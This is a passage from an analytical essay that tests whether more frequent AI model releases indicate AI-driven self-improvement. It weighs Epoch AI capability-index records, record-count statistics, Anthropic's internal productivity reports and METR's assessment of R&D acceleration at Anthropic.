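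| xAI's Grok, 4.3 Beta to 4.5 to 4.6 | 82 days | 35 days |

Most of these are minor versions, which a strict count would leave out. Still, if frequent releases were a sign of self-improvement, three more companies would have achieved it within about two months of each other. It seems more likely that they were responding to a common cause, such as each other's launches.

### Other reasons to release more often

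*Plotting AI model release cadence* acknowledges that more funding, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same chart. Funding is the most obvious of these explanations. Compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and a company with more chips can train and test more models at once. Growth in spending therefore predicts faster releases at the same two companies as self-improvement does.

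The effect of staff is harder to separate from that of self-improvement. The analysis notes that in the week of 19 June, Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the Transformer, joined OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. It treats these moves as predicted by the self-improvement argument. But talented people move to successful companies whatever the reason for the success, and their work then also speeds up releases.

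Releases can become more frequent without any change in research. Competition pushes companies to release models sooner, and a company can also market one model as three products or split the same yearly improvement across more releases.

How much should faster releases change anyone's mind, then? Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is speeding up a company's research. If it is, faster releases are 90% likely, and if it is not, they are still 70% likely because of money and competition. Seeing faster releases then raises the 30% to

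0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 36%

The inputs are invented, but the result is small whenever the other explanations account for the pattern nearly as well.

### More records or larger steps

Benchmark scores can at least show whether the steps are getting smaller. If progress means a rise in the best score so far, then

progress per year = new records per year × average gain per record

If the index rises 15 points a year, six records a year would mean steps of 2.5 points, and 15 records would mean steps of 1 point. Progress is equally fast in both cases, although the second would feel much busier.

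Epoch AI's capability index (the ECI) makes it possible to fill in the formula. The record counts below use its data as of 1 September 2026, and the release counts are Keenable's for ten developers:

| Year | Releases | New ECI records | Total gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 55 | 6 | 16.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 2025 | 84 | 7 | 12.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 2026, to 1 September | 55 (to 31 July) | 4 | 7.4 points | 1.9 points |

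The ten developers released far more models in 2025 than in 2024, but they set only one more record than the year before, and the best score rose by less. Most of the 2024 gain came from two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, which each raised the record by more than six points. The other four records that year added about one point each. Records since then have typically added more than those in early 2024, but much less than o1-mini and o1 did.

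The leading model also changes more often than it used to. GPT-4 held the top ECI score for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders from then to June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest lead was o1's, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets this as a sign that competition has become much fiercer and that jumps now come faster but are smaller.

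Many of these changes at the top are within the margin of error, because Epoch AI counts any increase as a new leader. GPT-5 Pro took the lead by 0.3 points, while the 90% interval around its score is more than three points wide. Epoch AI also sometimes recalculates old scores. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in the summer data and 0.8 points behind in the September data.

How much turnover has sped up depends heavily on the index. Keenable uses a different one, from the site temperature2, and averages the gaps between the latest five records. The same average for the ECI, worked out from Epoch AI's dates, changes far less:

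| Average gap between records | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| temperature2's index | 147 days | 16 days | 28 days |
| ECI | 58 days | 48 days | 41 days |

One index suggests a ninefold acceleration during 2025, partly reversed since, while the other suggests a slow, steady shortening. Quoting only the first row for 2025 gives a very misleading impression of the pace.

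### Records without progress

More releases produce more records even if models are not improving at all. Imagine that every new model gets a random score, with no upward trend. The first is a record automatically. The second has a one-in-two chance of beating it, the third has a one-in-three chance of being the best so far, and so on. The expected number of records among n models is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

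This gives 3.6, 4.6 and 5.0 records for the 21, 55 and 84 releases that Keenable counts in 2023, 2024 and 2025. A chart of the "best model of the year so far" would show more lead changes each year even if models were not improving.

This problem mostly disappears if the old record carries over into the new year. Keenable lists 84 releases before 2025 and 84 during it. If scores were random, the second 84 would be expected to set only ln(168/84), or about 0.7, new records. The ECI had seven in 2025, so models were improving. The number of records doesn't show how fast they improved, because that depends on the size of each gain.

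Measurement error adds a related bias. In the September data, four models have ECI scores between 161.1 and 162.5, each with an error of about 1.8 points (one standard deviation). If all four were equally capable and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 1.9 points too high on average, because it would be the one with the largest upward error. The errors are probably not independent, which makes the bias smaller. But the bias grows with the number of models tested, so more releases can raise the best score slightly even if the new models are no better.

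### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI's study of April 2026, corrects for release frequency. To see why, suppose that underlying capability rises steadily by 6 ECI points a year but the public sees it only when a new model comes out. The best public model is current when released and a full gap out of date just before the next release, so on average it lags by half a gap. That lag is 2.9 points with GPT-4's gap of 352 days and 0.4 points with a gap of seven weeks. Shortening the gap this way raises the average public frontier by 2.5 points, and a curve fitted across the change would show acceleration even though underlying capability rose steadily.

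Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways. In one, it drew a straight line between each record and the next, with a value for every day, so that a run of quick releases would not look like faster progress or get extra weight. All four led to the same conclusions.

The study applied this to four measures:

- the ECI;
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time;
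- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. They then refitted each curve to only the early data, compared its predictions for the next six months with what happened, added one more data point and repeated the test. This is a fairer test than checking which curve best fits the whole record, because a flexible curve can follow past noise and still forecast badly.

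Progress on the first three measures had clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. The best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones. Several steadily accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the results don't show whether progress changed speed once or is still speeding up, which matters greatly for a long forecast.

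WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained for that setting. It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress in other areas may have been slower.

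Judging by the timing, a new training method explains this acceleration better than AI self-improvement does. Reasoning models appeared in September 2024, but Anthropic says that Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's code until early 2025.

The update with September 2026 data puts the slope at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for earlier models. The 14-point trend stayed linear over two years in which the number of releases rose a lot. On 1 September the best score was nearly three points below the trend line, because no model since June had beaten Claude Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, so the shortfall may have been brief.

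Growth in METR's time horizon has sped up too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of the company's own use of AI, reports that the doubling time fell from about seven months to about four. It gives the example of three Claude models, about a year apart, that could complete tasks of 4 minutes, an hour and a half, and 12 hours. Those examples imply a doubling every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second, which is a slowdown, but three models are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

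### Why GPT-5 seemed a small step

GPT-5 disappointed some users when it came out in August 2025 because it was only slightly better than the models they already had. Epoch AI attributes the small improvement to more frequent releases in the previous two years rather than to slower progress. The ECI scores fit that explanation. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, but only 2.5 points higher than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

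Progress between whole generations also shows little sign of slowing. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The first gain took about 34 months and the second 29, so the time horizon doubled roughly every six months in both cases. Epoch AI cautions that comparing the models on other benchmarks is subjective. Almost every test on which GPT-3 got a meaningful score was too easy by the time of GPT-5, so no single set of questions can measure all three models.

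### Models that release dates miss

Companies can hold back a finished model for months. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. If Epoch AI's record used the announcement date, and the announced version was as good as the released one, o1 would have led for three days instead of 98.

A constant delay between finishing models and releasing them would not affect how often they come out. But if a company that finishes a model every four months cuts its delay from six months to two, it will release one extra model during the change, and its pace will look faster for a while.

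Some models become publicly known without an ordinary release. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but declined to release it publicly, saying it was too good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's researchers were already using the model, and in March 130 of them answered a survey about how much more they produced with it than without AI. Epoch AI's data also lists AI Co-Mathematician, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics research, as "Unreleased".

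Even an accurate count of releases may not show how fast research is moving, which weakens Mollick's argument. A company whose models speed up its research has a reason to keep the best one to itself for a time, both for safety and to stay ahead, so self-improvement could reduce the number of releases. Most of the delays that Marginal Revolution lists, such as legal approval and safety testing, come after the research, so a company could also do research twice as fast without releasing models more often.

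### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026. A typical engineer contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In the March survey, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

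The account also reports two tests of research skill:

- Each new Claude model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was.
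- Claude models suggested the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for Mythos Preview. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

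The second test shows improvement between models, but it doesn't show that Claude chooses better than researchers do, because Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researchers had made mistakes.

Even a real fourfold gain in some tasks would not make research four times as fast. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole goes faster by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Under Amdahl's law, which Anthropic cites, the part of the work that isn't sped up limits the overall gain. Speeding up half the work fourfold makes the whole 1.6 times as fast, and speeding up two-thirds of it fourfold makes the whole twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since its staff now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

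Critics doubt both Anthropic's evidence that AI could soon improve itself and its motive for saying so. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says that more AI-written code suggests a helpful tool rather than "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, calls the industry's talk of self-improvement a "hype train". The article notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public a few days earlier, so a dramatic account of its technology also served its business interests.

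Estimates from other sources are lower and vary widely. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared Anthropic's survey with a METR study that found programmers were only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated a 1.7-fold gain for AI research staff as a whole.

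### METR's assessment and how much it adds

The best direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the data covered unreleased models as well as released ones. This avoids the main weakness of release dates, which leave out unreleased models.

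METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, in METR's analysis, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models gave 1.4, either because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

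METR is confident that the acceleration doesn't come from faster growth in training compute, which is one way more money could have caused it. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private reports from August. The company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. A company that wanted only to impress investors would have rounded up to 2, so not all of the redactions point towards exaggeration.

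Several prominent forecasters changed their views after the assessment:

- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, write for the AI Futures Project. They take METR's figures to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about 2 to the power 0.8. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.
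- Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has crossed the threshold in its own safety policy for "dramatic acceleration". This requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause.
- Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

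All three rely on METR's assessment, so they are not independent confirmations. Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest influence on their update, which they wrote quickly and say may contain modelling errors. If METR's estimate were nearer 1.3, the low end of its range, much of the case for such early dates would disappear.

Public scores offer a rough check that doesn't depend on redacted data. The table gives the best ECI score on three dates, using Epoch AI's September figures and roughly the periods that METR compared:

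| | 1 March 2024 | 1 October 2025 | 1 September 2026 | Points per year, before and after October 2025 | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 126.5 | 146.9 | 162.5 | 12.9, then 17.0 | 1.3-fold |
| OpenAI | 126.2 | 150.0 | 161.7 | 15.0, then 12.8 | 0.9-fold |
| All developers | 126.5 | 150.0 | 162.5 | 14.8, then 13.6 | 0.9-fold |

The results depend heavily on the end date. Stopping on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, gives increases of 1.8-fold for Anthropic, 1.1-fold for OpenAI and 1.2-fold for all developers. With either end date, Anthropic's models have improved faster than before, which supports METR's finding that progress has sped up and fits the lower half of its range. METR's higher figures do not contradict these, because METR also had data from September and October, when both companies released stronger models.

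For OpenAI, the public scores up to September show little or no acceleration. Yet both companies made major releases 2.1 times as often as before.
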